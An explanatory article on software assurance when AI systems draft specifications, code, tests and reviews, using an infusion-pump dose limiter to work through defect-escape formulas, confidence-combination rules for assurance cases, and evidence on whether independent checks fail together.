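# Assurance of Software Pipelines That Mix AI-Generated and Human-Checked Steps

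## The stages of an AI-assisted software pipeline

Software assurance is the work of establishing how much confidence a program deserves before people rely on it, and on what grounds. Most programs reach their users through a series of steps called a pipeline: stating what the software is for, turning that into a precise specification, writing the code, writing the tests, reviewing the result, and building and releasing the software. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of the thinking and left the mechanical parts to tools. Now AI systems may draft the specification, write the code and tests, and review the result, while people look closely at some of the output and barely at the rest.

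A *stage* is a step that produces something later steps use, such as a specification, code, a test suite or a build. A *check* is a step that examines a stage's output and can reject it, so a scan whose warnings nobody has to act on is not a check. Writing a test suite is a stage, and running the suite is a check on the code. A compiler is both a stage and a check, because it translates source code into a build the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language.

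For example, the manufacturer of an infusion pump, a bedside device that pushes a drug from a bag into a patient's vein, might need a small routine that caps the dose rate. Whatever a nurse types in, the patient must get no more drug per hour than the prescription allows. A person writes that requirement. An AI system drafts the specification, the code and the tests. A person reads the specification and reviews the code, and a compiler builds the release. The routine might be ten lines long, and the arrangement is ordinary apart from the stakes.

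### From requirement to specification

The requirement states, in ordinary language, what people need from the software. For the pump, the requirement is that the patient never receives more than the prescribed maximum dose per hour. People still usually write the requirement. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes developers who increasingly define the plan and agree on an approach, then hand the implementation to one or more AI agents (systems that can edit files, run programs and carry out many steps by themselves). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similar division of work in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of its own engineering, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

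Most problems with requirements are omissions. "Per hour" could mean in any sixty minutes, or on average over a day. The sentence also doesn't cover a pump that has lost its stored limit after a power cut. Someone who knows infusion therapy fills such gaps without noticing them. An AI system drafting from the same sentence also fills them, and the finished draft may not show that other readings were possible.

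The specification is supposed to remove that latitude by defining inputs, outputs and behaviour precisely enough that someone could determine whether a given program complies. Suppose the AI drafts this specification: the routine takes a requested flow and a limit, both in millilitres per hour; it returns the smaller of the two; the result is always a number between zero and the limit.

The draft is short, clear and wrong. The requirement concerns the dose, which is a mass of drug, and the draft caps the flow, which is a volume of liquid. The concentration of the drug in the bag links them:

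dose rate (mg/h) = concentration (mg/mL) × flow (mL/h)

If the maximum dose is 5 mg per hour and the bag's concentration is 1 mg/mL, a limit of 5 mL per hour enforces the maximum. If the pharmacy supplies a bag at 2 mg/mL and the limit isn't changed, the pump can deliver 10 mg per hour, twice the maximum, even though the routine still meets its specification.

Engineers therefore distinguish verification from validation. *Verification* checks whether a product meets its specification. *Validation* checks whether the specification is right, meaning that a product which met it would do what people need. The flow cap would pass verification. Any check against the specification, whether a test or a mathematical proof, will miss the error, however carefully it is done. In the pump's pipeline, validation depends on one person reading one short document and asking why the milligrams are missing.

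### Code, tests and review

The AI writes code from the specification. A first version might return the limit if the request is larger, and otherwise return the request. This is correct for ordinary inputs. But computers represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, with a special value called "not a number", and checking whether that value is larger than another number always gives false. So if an earlier calculation goes wrong and produces this value as the request, the routine returns it unchanged and the motor controller receives it as an instruction. Verification can find this error because the code violates a specification that is correct on this point.

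Both flaws are *defects*, meaning things that are wrong in a specification, a piece of code, a test or a build. A *failure* is an event in which the running software does something it should not. The not-a-number defect does no harm until the earlier calculation goes wrong, which may take years. The flow cap harms nobody on a ward that stocks only one strength of bag. A count of defects is a poor guide to how often the software will fail, because one defect in code that runs often can cause thousands of failures, while a hundred defects in code that never runs cause none. Most checks in a pipeline still look for defects, because before release there are few failures in real use to observe.

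Testing is a separate stage. Each test feeds the routine an input and compares the output with an expected value, which the AI takes from the specification in this pipeline. The suite will confirm that a request for 8 mL per hour under a limit of 5 comes back as 5, but no test will vary the concentration, because the specification doesn't include it. A suite can also leave out important inputs, such as not-a-number, or be so loose that it passes whatever the code does. The human reader sees the specification and the code but not the tests, so the only visible result of a weak suite is a list of passes, which looks reassuring.

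Data on who writes tests are poorer than data on who writes code. In a survey of companies by the consultancy BCG (2025), fewer than 10% deployed generative AI tools for testing and quality assurance. That figure is a year old and probably understates current use, since a coding agent can write tests during a coding task without anyone deploying a testing tool. Still, companies seem to use AI more for coding than for testing. Hale (2026), in *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner*, reported in October on new research in which companies still mostly used AI to write code faster.

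The next stage is review, in which a reviewer approves or rejects a pull request, a proposal from a developer or an agent to merge a set of changes into the shared code. A good reviewer can notice problems that no test covers, such as a wrong specification, but a hurried one approves code because it looks plausible. The pump's reviewer has a fair chance of noticing such problems in a ten-line change. Most reviewers face much larger changes, and some teams now have an AI reviewer read them first.

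At Anthropic, for instance, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. A retrospective analysis by the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is an estimate of the reviewer's *catch rate*, which is the share of defects of a given kind that a check detects among those that reach it. These bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place at the time, so catching a third of them is a real gain, although the other two thirds would still have got through. Because Anthropic says its human engineers wrote the code, the figure has little bearing on how well Claude reviews code that Claude wrote.

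### Build and release

The build turns the approved source code into the program that will run on the pump. Engineers automated this stage long before coding agents arrived. *Survey Questions*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, lists the usual signs of continuous integration, including that each commit (a saved change to the code) triggers an automated build and that automated builds and tests run at least daily. A compiler processes all the code it is given, but compilers have bugs, and a build can pull in an outdated library or apply a setting that switches off a safety check. Such defects are awkward because the pump then runs a program that doesn't quite match the code people reviewed.

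Release is the decision to put the build into use. An *escape* is a defect that passes every check and reaches the released software. If the person reading the pump's specification misses the confusion of flow with dose, the error will very likely escape, because the tests and the compiler have nothing to compare it with. The code review is the last chance to catch it, but the same person would have to notice what they missed the first time.

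People tend to keep the release decision even where they have given up most of the work before it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that people there still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. People also intervened during the work, at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent four to eight hours. These numbers describe research work, so they are only a rough guide to practice at a company that ships pumps.

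### How much code AI writes, and who reviews it

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, is the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Anthropic states in the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Montoro points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not specify how much of the code goes into production without human retouching. Anthropic's earlier figure, more than 80% in May, was a share of merged code, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

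Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports this figure alongside the available surveys and notes that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured. Sonar, which sells code verification tools, provides the closest figure to an industry-wide one. Its *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* estimates that AI writes 65% of committed code and reports that 76% of developers cannot verify it fast enough.

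The most detailed current figures on who reviews AI-generated code come from a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it, reported in Kerner (2026), *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain from findings that human reviewers are overloaded and that agents review their own work. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, while 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. These groups overlap, so the 47% is not the share of teams whose code no human reviews.

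Manual review does not always mean that the reviewer fully understands the code. When asked how well they understand it, 58% of respondents said that they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. For that 11%, manual review adds little to what the tests already established. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change could spread.

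The growing number and size of pull requests explain much of this. Half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, 67% said pull requests had grown in size, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. These answers are impressions, and the survey's sponsor has a product to sell. However, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same pressure in a report by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools.

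One response to the code review bottleneck is to add more AI. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests. A team can now use one supplier's AI both to write a change and to review it. Another response is to skip human review of changes that look low-risk. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review.

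In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects a team from false alarms but not from defects the tool misses. Only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, and the rest would struggle to estimate what share of defects any of their checks catches, human or AI. Respondents also disagreed about accountability. When one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaves, and 14% the person who approved it.

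Suppose the pump routine has an approved specification, reviewed code, passing tests and a clean build. One person has read the specification once, while the code has been checked by a reviewer, a test suite and a compiler. Which stage limits the manufacturer's overall confidence, and would a better code reviewer change that? One AI system wrote both the code and the tests from the same specification, which the code reviewer has already accepted. Do the checks fail together, so that several give little more assurance than one? If a regulator or a hospital asked why this routine may run on a patient, what argument (called a safety case in safety engineering) would justify the release?

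## How confidence depends on the weakest stage

People often say that a pipeline is only as good as its weakest stage, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that the product will contain whatever defects the worst-covered stage lets through, however good the other stages get. It can mean that nobody should be more confident in the product than in the least certain claim it depends on. Or it can mean that the least reliable generator limits the whole pipeline, so that if an AI system often writes bad code, the product must be bad too, whatever the later stages do.

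The claim about generators is false, and a manufacturer who believes it may spend a lot of money on the wrong stage. The claims about defects and about belief are true but less informative than they sound, because each gives only a best-case limit, and the actual figure can be much worse.

### Counting the defects that escape

Suppose stage i introduces dᵢ defects, and each later check j catches a share cᵢⱼ of the stage-i defects that reach it. The check lets the rest go by, so what survives is dᵢ multiplied by (1 − cᵢⱼ) once for every later check. Adding up over the stages gives

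expected escapes = Σᵢ dᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − cᵢⱼ)

Here are some invented figures for 1,000 changes to the software of an infusion pump.

| Stage | Defects introduced | First check | Second check | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 20 | A person reads it and catches 50%, leaving 10 | Code review catches 10% of those | 9 |
| Code | 100 | Tests catch 80%, leaving 20 | Code review catches 60% of those | 8 |
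| Build | 5 | None | None | 5 |

In total, 22 defects escape. The specification is the weakest stage in the sense that its defects account for the most escapes, even though it introduces only 20 of the 125 defects. The confusion of flow with dose is a specification defect. An AI system that wrote flawless code would prevent 8 escapes and leave 14.

Extra effort doesn't necessarily do the most good at the stage that contributes the most escapes. All 100 code defects reach the tests, and the reviewer misses 40% of what the tests miss, so raising the tests' catch rate by one percentage point removes 0.4 escapes per 1,000 changes. The same improvement in the specification reader's catch rate removes only 0.18. But better tests can prevent at most 8 escapes in total, and each point above 80% is usually harder to gain than the last. Checking builds could prevent at most 5, but it may take little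 effort, because a short script can compare compiler settings and library versions with an approved list.

The formula predates AI coding by decades. *Prioritization of Software Process Improvements* (Beckhaus, Karg and colleagues, 2009) describes the version used in COQUALMO, a model Chulani published in 1999 to predict how many defects remain in a finished program. The paper traces the idea to Jones, who in 1975 pictured defects flowing through tanks and pipes, and to Boehm's work of 1981. COQUALMO treats requirements, design and coding defects separately. For each type, it multiplies the number of defects introduced by one minus the removal factor for each of automated analysis, peer review and testing, then applies a calibration factor from historical data.

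Beckhaus and colleagues asked which of those three checks a company should improve first. The answer depends on the share of defects each check lets through. Raising a check's catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the defects that get past it, while raising it from 10% to 20% cuts them by only a ninth. In three development projects, one at a medium-sized company and two at a large European software vendor, they calculated that testing should be improved first, although all three projects already tested to a very high standard. Raising testing by one more level would remove an estimated 45% of the remaining code defects. The removal factors came from a 1990s poll of experts, so they are less applicable to AI-written code than the structure of the formula is.

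The formula uses the reviewer's catch rate on defects that the tests missed, which is 60% in the table. A manufacturer would more naturally measure the reviewer on a general sample of defects, which could overstate this rate because the defects that tests miss may well be harder for the reviewer too. If the reviewer catches only 30% of those, 14 code defects escape, and the code replaces the specification as the weakest stage.

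The formula also gives every defect the same weight, so a misspelt warning counts as much as a doubled dose. A manufacturer can multiply each row by an estimate of harm, which would probably increase the specification's lead over the other rows. The formula also leaves out new defects that people and agents introduce while fixing old ones.

### Why an unreliable generator need not limit the result

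In the invented figures, the coding stage introduces 80% of all defects but contributes 36% of the escapes, while the build introduces 4% and contributes 23%. The number of defects a stage introduces is a poor guide to how much it limits the product, because the checks catch a larger share of defects from some stages than from others.

The manufacturer might even do better with a worse generator. Suppose it switches to a cheaper AI system that makes twice as many coding mistakes, and spends the savings on tests that catch 95% of them. Of 200 code defects, 10 get past the tests, and the reviewer misses 4 of those, so half as many code defects escape as before.

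The generator's quality still matters. Suppose an agent gets a routine right one time in ten and retries until its code passes a check that accepts all correct code and rejects 99% of incorrect code. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and pass, but 9 of the 900 incorrect ones also pass, so about 8% of the accepted code is wrong. If the agent were right nine times in ten, the same check would accept 1 incorrect routine alongside 900 correct ones, and about 0.1% of the accepted code would be wrong.

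The quality of the generator matters more when the check is weaker. If a check never accepts a wrong answer, a bad generator wastes time and computing but doesn't make the result wrong. Machine-checked proofs come close to that, as long as the statement proved is the one people needed.

### Belief that every stage did its job

The 22 escapes are an average over a thousand changes. A manufacturer about to ship one dose-limiting routine has a different question, which is how sure it can be that this particular routine is right. Confidence in this sense is an assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. An assessor of the pump might settle on these figures (again invented):

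- the requirement covers every situation that matters: 0.95
- the specification captures the requirement: 0.90
- the code meets the specification: 0.99
- the build matches the code: 0.99
- the factory installs that build: 0.99

The argument for shipping needs all five. (The pump might be safe by luck even if one is false, but nobody should rely on that.) How confident can the assessor be that all five hold? The answer depends on how the doubts overlap, and the individual figures don't settle that. They do fix a range, known as the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ,

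max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ confidence that all hold ≤ smallest cᵢ

For the pump, this gives a confidence between 0.82 and 0.90. The doubts about the five claims are 5%, 10%, 1%, 1% and 1%. If no two claims ever fail together, the doubts add up to 18%, which leaves a confidence of 0.82. If the specification is wrong whenever any claim fails, the total doubt is the specification's 10%, which leaves 0.90. If the claims are independent, multiplying the confidences gives about 0.83.

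Overall confidence can't exceed confidence in the weakest claim, however much the other claims improve. If a perfect code review made the manufacturer certain that the code met the specification, the range would move only from 0.82–0.90 to 0.83–0.90. If a pharmacist's review raised confidence in the specification to 0.99, the range would become 0.91–0.95, and the requirement would become the weakest claim. A better code reviewer would therefore barely raise confidence in this pump unless the reviewer also asked why the milligrams are missing.

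When an argument needs several claims to hold at once, it is better for the doubts about them to overlap, because one bad scenario then accounts for several doubts. Overlap is a problem for redundant checks, since a second check adds little if it misses the same defects as the first.

Many small doubts can also lower confidence as much as one large one. With twenty claims at 0.99 each, confidence that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, and multiplying gives 0.82. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, met this problem when they tried to quantify confidence in part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. That part needed seven figures from assessors. To reach 95% confidence overall, each figure had to be about 99.3%, whether the confidences were multiplied or the doubts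 added. Barrett and colleagues thought such figures would be extremely hard to reach, given the gaps in understanding of the most advanced AI systems.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby gave up their old rules

Barrett and colleagues took their arithmetic from Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI. The two developed a method for building assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system deserves trust. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advised against putting numbers on the weight of evidence, but in papers from 2022 and 2024 they gave two rules for calculating confidence. An assessor could multiply the confidences in the subclaims if the subclaims were independent, or add up the doubts if the subclaims might be correlated. Adding up the doubts gives the lower Fréchet bound.

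Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. Under both, the confidence figure shrinks at every level of the argument, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low. Barrett and colleagues had noticed that adding any claim with any doubt attached reduces it, so a more thorough argument tends to score worse than a sloppy one. For example, an assessor who breaks a vague claim into ten careful ones may end up with a lower figure.

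Bloomfield and Rushby's deeper objection is that both rules barely account for why an argument has several subclaims. Logically, the subclaims all play the same role, since every one must be true. But two subclaims may cover different situations, or they may be two lines of evidence about the same situation, in which case having both should raise confidence.

Their new method starts from *concerns*, which are specific scenarios in which the main claim would be false. An assessor's doubt is the total probability of those scenarios. Each subclaim rules out some of them, so the calculation depends on how much of the doubt the subclaims remove together and how much the parts they remove overlap.

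Most steps in an argument also make sense only if some condition holds, for instance that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby call this condition a *sideclaim*, and multiply the result of each step by the confidence in its sideclaim.

### Four ways for subclaims to combine

In a *diversity* argument, two or more lines of evidence support the same claim in different ways. If they are independent, a concern survives only if all of them leave it standing, so the doubts multiply:

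doubt in the claim = doubt₁ × doubt₂ × … × doubtₙ

If the tests alone would justify 0.95 confidence that the pump's code meets its specification, and the code review alone would justify 0.80, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. The 0.99 in the list above could have come from this calculation. But the result applies only to the claim that the code meets its specification, and doesn't reduce doubt about the specification itself.

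Confidence from combining two kinds of evidence depends heavily on the sideclaim that they are different enough. In an example of Bloomfield and Rushby's, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis (a tool's examination of code without running it) gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but this drops to 89.5% if the assessor is only 90% sure of the sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But 89.5% is less than the 95% an assessor would report from testing alone, and extra evidence that agrees with the old should not make anyone less confident. A sensible assessor would treat the higher single figure as a minimum.

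That floor is the right answer under *containment*, where one line of evidence removes only concerns that another has already removed. The general rule is

confidence in the claim ≥ the largest of the individual confidences

If the pump's reviewer mostly checks that the code runs and passes its tests, as some respondents to the LeadDev survey do, the review is contained in the testing and adds no confidence. Confidence that the code meets its specification is then 0.95 instead of 0.99, and multiplying along the whole list gives 0.80 instead of 0.83. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for containment in building an argument, but they keep it as a cautious limit for cases where nobody can justify assuming independence. Such cases must be common where one AI system writes both the code and the tests.

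The gap between the two assumptions depends on how good the evidence is. With two lines of evidence that each give 49% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby get a combined confidence of 74% if the two are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all.

Subclaims may instead divide up the territory, each covering its own hazard, component or operating condition. In this *partitioned* case, every part gets a weight for its share of the total concern or risk, the weights add up to one, and

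confidence in the claim = Σᵢ weightᵢ × confidence within part i

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else for 10%, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying it by the 99% confidence in the sideclaim that these parts cover all the risk without overlapping gives 89.6%.

Suppose an assessor of the pump is worried about concentration and splits the claim "the patient never gets too much" by situation. Confidence is 0.99 with a standard-strength bag, 0.40 with any other strength, and 0.90 after a power cut. If the assessor weights the situations by concern, with 30% for standard bags, 50% for other strengths and 20% for power cuts, the average is 0.68. If the assessor weights them by hours of use, with 95% for standard bags, 3% for other strengths and 2% for power cuts,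 the average is 0.97, although the evidence is the same. The weights need to reflect where the danger lies, even though hours of use are easy to look up.

This rule's weighted average can also exceed the smallest figure that goes into it, unlike the probability that several things are all true. Confidence that the pump is safe in all three situations cannot exceed 0.40, whichever weights the assessor picks. Bloomfield and Rushby know that their number differs from this probability. In their scheme, logic already requires each subclaim to be true, and the number measures how much of the concern the evidence has dealt with. But someone who sees only "0.97" will probably take it for the chance that the pump is safe.

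When each subclaim builds on the one before, the case is *cumulative*. The assessor multiplies, taking each confidence on the assumption that the earlier subclaims hold:

confidence in the claim = P(c₁) × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given c₁ and c₂) × …

Bloomfield and Rushby borrow their example from Barrett and colleagues. A developer claims that it can take a dangerous AI system offline within a week of a new kind of attack. Monitoring has to detect the attack within a day (48% confidence), the developer has to revise its safety case within five days of that (81%), and it has to switch the system off within a day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds (56%). The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of zero. Multiplying the three confidences gives about 22%. Multiplication is exact here, without assuming independence, because each step already presupposes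 the one before it.

A software pipeline has a similar structure. The claim about the code assumes that the specification is sound, and the claim about the build assumes that the code is correct. If the assessor chose each of the five figures for the pump on the assumption that everything upstream was right, then 0.83 is the correct overall figure rather than a guess between the bounds. The old product rule therefore still applies across successive stages, while diversity or containment better describes how several checks on a single stage combine.

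The choice of rule can matter more than the figures put into it. The table uses an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, with three subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Rule | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, nothing known about overlap | 0.55 |
| Product | All needed, independent | 0.612 |
| Cumulative, with later steps at 0.89 and 0.95 given the earlier ones | Each builds on the last | 0.761 |
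| Partitioned, equal weights | Each covers its own part | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Each covers its own part | 0.865 |
| Containment | One covers all that the others cover | 0.90 |
| Diversity | Same claim, independent evidence | 0.997 |

An assessor who wants a high confidence figure can cut the doubt from 45% to 0.3% just by describing three weak stages as diverse evidence for one claim. Readers should therefore check how the assessor classified the subclaims before looking at the confidence in each.

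Some arguments don't fit any row. The pump's code and its tests both come from one specification, so an error there corrupts both the code and the expected values that should have exposed it. For cases like this, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which judgements depend on which, backed by a table of probabilities. In their example, the software and the test oracle (whatever decides whether a test has passed) both depend on the specification. They admit that the probabilities are "plucked from the air", and value the network mainly for trying out alternatives. Doing so reveals that a poor oracle, which the original argument had assumed to be correct, was lowering confidence throughout the argument.

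A single probability also doesn't show whether the assessor has mixed evidence or hardly any. *Subjective logic* instead splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) carries such opinions up through an argument and varies the opinion about one assumption from full belief, through a mixture of 0.6 belief, 0.3 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, to total disbelief. As belief in the assumption falls, confidence in the top claim falls and the estimate becomes less certain. For the pump, the assumption to vary would be that the pharmacy supplies only one strength of bag. Bloomfield and Rushby think this family of methods fits poorly with their own, because it mixes up whether an argument is sound with how strong it is.

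### Can such numbers mislead?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve published methods for calculating confidence and found implausible results for nine of them. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to start from. They built their counterexamples by making small changes to the examples in the original papers, so that a method's inventors could not easily object that the inputs were unreasonable.

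In one counterexample, an assessor applies a method that averages over hazards to a system with 21 of them. Formal proofs support the claim that the designers have eliminated each of the first twenty, and the assessor rates each proof's sufficiency at 0.80. The assessor rates the other evidence, for the last hazard, at 0.815. The claim that all hazards are under control then scores 0.801. Now suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so its proof doesn't show what everyone thought. The assessor cuts that rating from 0.80 to 0.05, but the overall score drops only to 0.765, and the argument is still acceptable by the method's standards. Proving that the pump's flow never exceeds its limit would be a similar mistake, and averaging over twenty sound proofs would hide it too.

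Graydon and Holloway then merge the first nineteen hazards into one broad hazard. The system and the evidence stay the same, but the bad proof is now one item in three, so the score falls. They print 0.079, which comes from dividing the sum for three hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555. The correct drop is much smaller than the printed one, but it is still far too large when only the grouping of the hazards has changed.

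Multiplying confidence levels exaggerates small problems, although averaging them can hide a serious one. Graydon and Holloway apply a method that multiplies to an example with twenty hazards. The assessor is certain that the designers have dealt with four, has very high confidence about thirteen and has high confidence about three, but the result is very low confidence that the system is safe. The method gives the same rating when the assessor is certain about nineteen hazards and has almost no evidence that the designers have dealt with the other one. A regulator who set a threshold high enough to reject the second argument would also have to reject the first, which is ordinary and fairly good.

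Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer is that confidence should be calculated only after the argument has passed a logical check. Assessors first look for objections and resolve them, and confirm that the argument is logically sound, with every claim accepted as true. A claim resting on a faulty proof would fail at that point, and so would the pump's 0.40 for unusual bags. They give the same answer about a method in which confidence that a hazard list is complete could fall from 99.9% to 0.1% while confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. They would reject a list that bad outright. Even if someone did the calculation, their rule multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim, so the total would collapse too.

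The soundness check rules out the glaring counterexamples but is less effective against mild ones. If assessors somewhat generously accept a claim at 0.70 as true alongside twenty claims at 0.99, the argument passes the check with an average of 0.976, even though the probability that all 21 claims hold cannot exceed 0.70. Bloomfield and Rushby say that putting numbers on claims helps reveal weak ones like this, and it does if somebody reads the individual numbers as well as the overall figure. They also still recommend the old product and sum-of-doubts rules as supplementary warnings, because a single weak claim strongly affects their results.

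Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about hazard lists is less convincing. They take two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If an assessor replaces the 95% subclaim with ten smaller ones at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived because a good argument divides along natural lines, and they expect confidence in each smaller piece to be lower than in the whole. That may be true when the pieces are parts of one test campaign, but a narrower claim is often easier to be sure of. Their own formula offers a better defence. If the smaller subclaims share the original's weight, the average stays at 72.5% however many there are. The average rises because every item on the list gets equal weight, which Graydon and Holloway had found in every published example over hazards that supplied weights.

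Graydon and Holloway also object that there is little evidence that the methods work. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a method, and they found only two attempts to meet it. In one, 31 master's students judged some small arguments. The method's results differed from the students' judgments by roughly one step on a verbal scale, about as much as the students' own judgments changed on a second try. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby derive their rules from ordinary probability, which is a better foundation than some earlier methods had, but they don't report a trial in which different assessors used the rules on the same system and reached similar figures.

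Without such trials, a figure like 0.83 can look more solid than the judgement behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this danger and cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather. But they also cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where vague wording gave no protection either, because people read "fair chance" in different ways.

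Graydon and Holloway also ask what anyone is supposed to do with the number. Few of the papers they reviewed say whether 80% confidence is plenty or far too little. Bloomfield and Rushby offer part of an answer, a formula that connects confidence in an argument to the risk of relying on it:

risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + doubt × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the pump would cause a serious overdose once in a million years of use if the argument for it is right, and once in a hundred years if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.83, the risk is about 1.7 in a thousand per year, and nearly all of it comes from the 17% chance that the argument is wrong. Making the pump ten times safer if the argument is right would barely change the total risk. Having the pharmacist review the specification would raise confidence to 0.91 and cut the risk almost in half.

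## What makes two checks independent

The pump's assessor combined 95% confidence from the tests with 80% from the code review to get 99%, by multiplying the doubts of 5% and 20%. This is valid only if the checks have *failure independence*, meaning that when one check misses a defect, the other is no more likely to miss it. Engineers also use "independent" to mean *organisational independence*, the separation of the people, teams or tools that do the work from those that check it. A manufacturer can get organisational independence by hiring an outside firm, but that alone does not justify multiplying the doubts.

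### What a contract can require

NASA requires independent verification and validation for human spaceflight, for missions costing more than a billion dollars, and for some smaller projects. *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, part of NASA's software engineering handbook, sets three conditions for independence. Technical independence means the reviewers took no part in developing the system. Managerial independence means they answer to a separate chain of command and decide for themselves what to analyse, how and when. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control their budget. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) uses the same three conditions in its definition. It also cites IEEE 1012, the general standard for this work, of which the current edition is IEEE (2025). Some certification rules also require someone other than the author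 to do particular checks.

The managerial and financial conditions protect reviewers from pressure, since a reviewer who is afraid to reject anything provides no check. The technical condition is meant to bring a fresh view, and NASA wants reviewers to start early enough to form their own understanding of the system. But someone who has never worked on a project can still think like the people who did, because they took the same courses and read the same specification.

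Suppose the pump manufacturer hires a firm that meets all three conditions and gives it the specification. The firm writes its own tests, which confirm that the flow never exceeds the limit but, like the manufacturer's tests, miss the confusion of flow with dose. Conversely, if one engineer runs a static analysis tool and then tests the code, the two checks have no organisational independence, but they may miss quite different defects.

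### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of failure independence used programs instead of reviewers. In *N-version programming*, several teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the versions vote at run time. If the versions failed independently, a few fairly good ones could make a very reliable system. Some advocates hoped companies could then spend less on testing each version.

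Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

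Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Writing versions at separate universities didn't help much. One Virginia version and one California version failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence.

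Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and roughly half of them involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed none of the shared faults on the specification, which had already been through an earlier experiment that exposed its ambiguities.

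The same mistake did not always produce simultaneous failures. The cosine error made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Different mistakes could also cause failures on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Other errors looked unrelated but affected the same inputs, because those inputs caused trouble in several parts of the solution. A manufacturer who sees no overlap between two lists of bugs could therefore be wrong to conclude that the programs will fail independently.

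Advocates of N-version programming objected that the students' methods were too casual. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities, built with methods close to those the critics recommended. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, also had to reject the assumption that versions fail independently. The programs in both experiments were small, so the size of the effect may differ in other software, but I don't expect larger programs to be free of it.

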